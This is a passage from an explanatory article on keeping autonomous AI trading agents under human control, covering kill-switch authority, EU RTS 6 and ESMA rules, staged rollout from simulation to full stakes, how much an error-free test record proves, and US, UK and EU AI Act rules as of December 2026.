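Someone must have the authority to halt the agent without asking permission. RTS 6 requires senior management to designate the person who authorises each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. Firms must also record who made and approved every material change, and when. A trader can send an order that the limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised that specific trade.

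Naming someone as responsible for the agent is not enough if that person is asleep when the alarm goes off. The grocer could let her bot trade only while she is awake, find somebody to cover the other hours, or set much lower limits at night and rely on automatic halts.

ESMA's guidance makes a firm that uses somebody else's algorithm fully and solely responsible for following the trading rules. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. Anyone who rents an agent should find out whether they can suspend it on their own before they need to.

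Zheng and colleagues argue that an organisation should never give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. They expect that once nobody supervises individual steps, failures will come more often from bad goals and constraints than from mistakes in execution. This suggests that whoever set an unsupervised agent's limits should answer for its failures, since the employee on duty may have had no chance to prevent them.

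The position is less clear for consumers. Breeden lists questions that regulators and industry have yet to settle about agents that shop and pay, including how a user consents to a series of purchases and who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong or fraudulent one. Until they do, the grocer can limit her losses more reliably by using a prepaid card than by disputing purchases with her bank.

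### Four stages on the way to full autonomy

An owner can introduce these protections while the agent's mistakes are still cheap, and give it more freedom as the evidence improves.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trade invented money | Hundreds of varied runs with no serious error | An error that nobody can explain |
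| Live data, no money | Write orders that nobody sends | Orders stay within every limit, and results hold up after realistic costs | Behaviour differs from the simulation without a good reason |
| Small stakes | Send real orders at about 1% of the planned size | The agent's records match the broker's, and every limit and the kill switch have worked in a drill | Records disagree, or a limit triggers for an unknown reason |
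| Full stakes | Trade at the planned size | The same checks continue to pass | Any of the above, or a change to the model, prompt, data or tools |

Each stage can reveal something the previous one could not. Live data contains errors and events that the simulation's designer didn't think of. But if the agent's orders aren't sent, the owner can't see whether they would find a buyer or how they would change the price the agent reads next. Small real orders test the connection to the broker but are too small to move most prices. The owner should therefore increase the amount at stake in steps, perhaps to 5%, then 25%, then the full amount, and compare the prices the agent gets at each size.

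RTS 6 requires part of this sequence. Firms must test algorithms outside their trading environment and, before launch, set limits on the number of products and markets, the size and number of orders, and the positions. The regulation's introduction calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at launch, even if the algorithm has already worked well in another market. Firms must also check once a year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

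Before the agent starts to make money, the owner should write down the reasons for stepping back, because afterwards it will be tempting to explain away a warning. If the records of an agent at full stakes stop matching the broker's, for example, the agent could return to small stakes rather than start again, and keep providing evidence while somebody looks for the cause.

ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It recommends that firms consider new tests after changes such as retraining a model, replacing a data source or altering the kill switch. If an agent is built on another company's model, its owner should also keep it on one version of that model where the supplier allows it, so that the agent doesn't change suddenly.

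### How much an error-free record proves

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the owner looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With an error rate any higher than this, a clean record would be even less likely.

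| Runs without an error | Highest error rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on an agent's error rate is still about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could make 100 errors a day. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the owner would need about 470 runs with no more than that one error to bring it back to 1%. If the owner fixes the fault, the count starts again from zero because the agent is now a new version.

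Runs that share the same conditions count for less. For groups of *m* similar runs, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, a rough correction is:

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 300 runs come from 30 days with ten runs each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 55 independent runs. The highest plausible error rate is then about 5% instead of 1%.

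This matters most for rare conditions, such as the day the wholesaler changes its product codes. To show from experience alone that such a day comes less than once in 1,000 days, the grocer would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. If she thinks of it, she can test the agent on new product codes in an afternoon. For conditions nobody has thought of, no practical trial will be long enough, so hard limits have to keep the loss affordable.

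### Rules in force in December 2026

In the United States, the main rule for trading agents applies to brokers. The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would push a customer's total, or the broker's own, above a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

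Some firms still have weak controls. *Market Access Rule*, a report by the brokerage industry regulator FINRA, describes firms that had not set reasonable order limits or capital thresholds. Even a well-run broker sets its thresholds mainly to protect itself and the market. A loss that would ruin the grocer might fall well below those thresholds, so she still needs her own limits.

The EU's RTS 6 is more detailed, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, adds conduct rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The EU rules apply even if a person approves each order, because ESMA treats trading as algorithmic whenever software decides something like the price, timing or quantity.

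After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls. Most firms had built order limits into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. The British regulator also found significant variation in a sample of trading firms, according to *FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. These reviews show how well firms follow the rules but not how many accidents the rules prevent, and regulators wrote the rules before anyone traded with language models. Bilal and colleagues similarly argue that, in computer networks, proof that a safety check works for ordinary software is not yet evidence that it works with an AI agent.

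The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People must be able to understand such a system well enough to oversee it, and to override or stop it. This duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the amendment did not change the oversight duty itself.

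Even when the duty takes effect, it will not cover most trading agents, because the Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, according to ESMA. The EU reviews the list every year. In Britain, the Bank of England continues to review its approach of applying the same rules to every technology, and its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Breeden has said the existing rules were not built with autonomous agents in mind.
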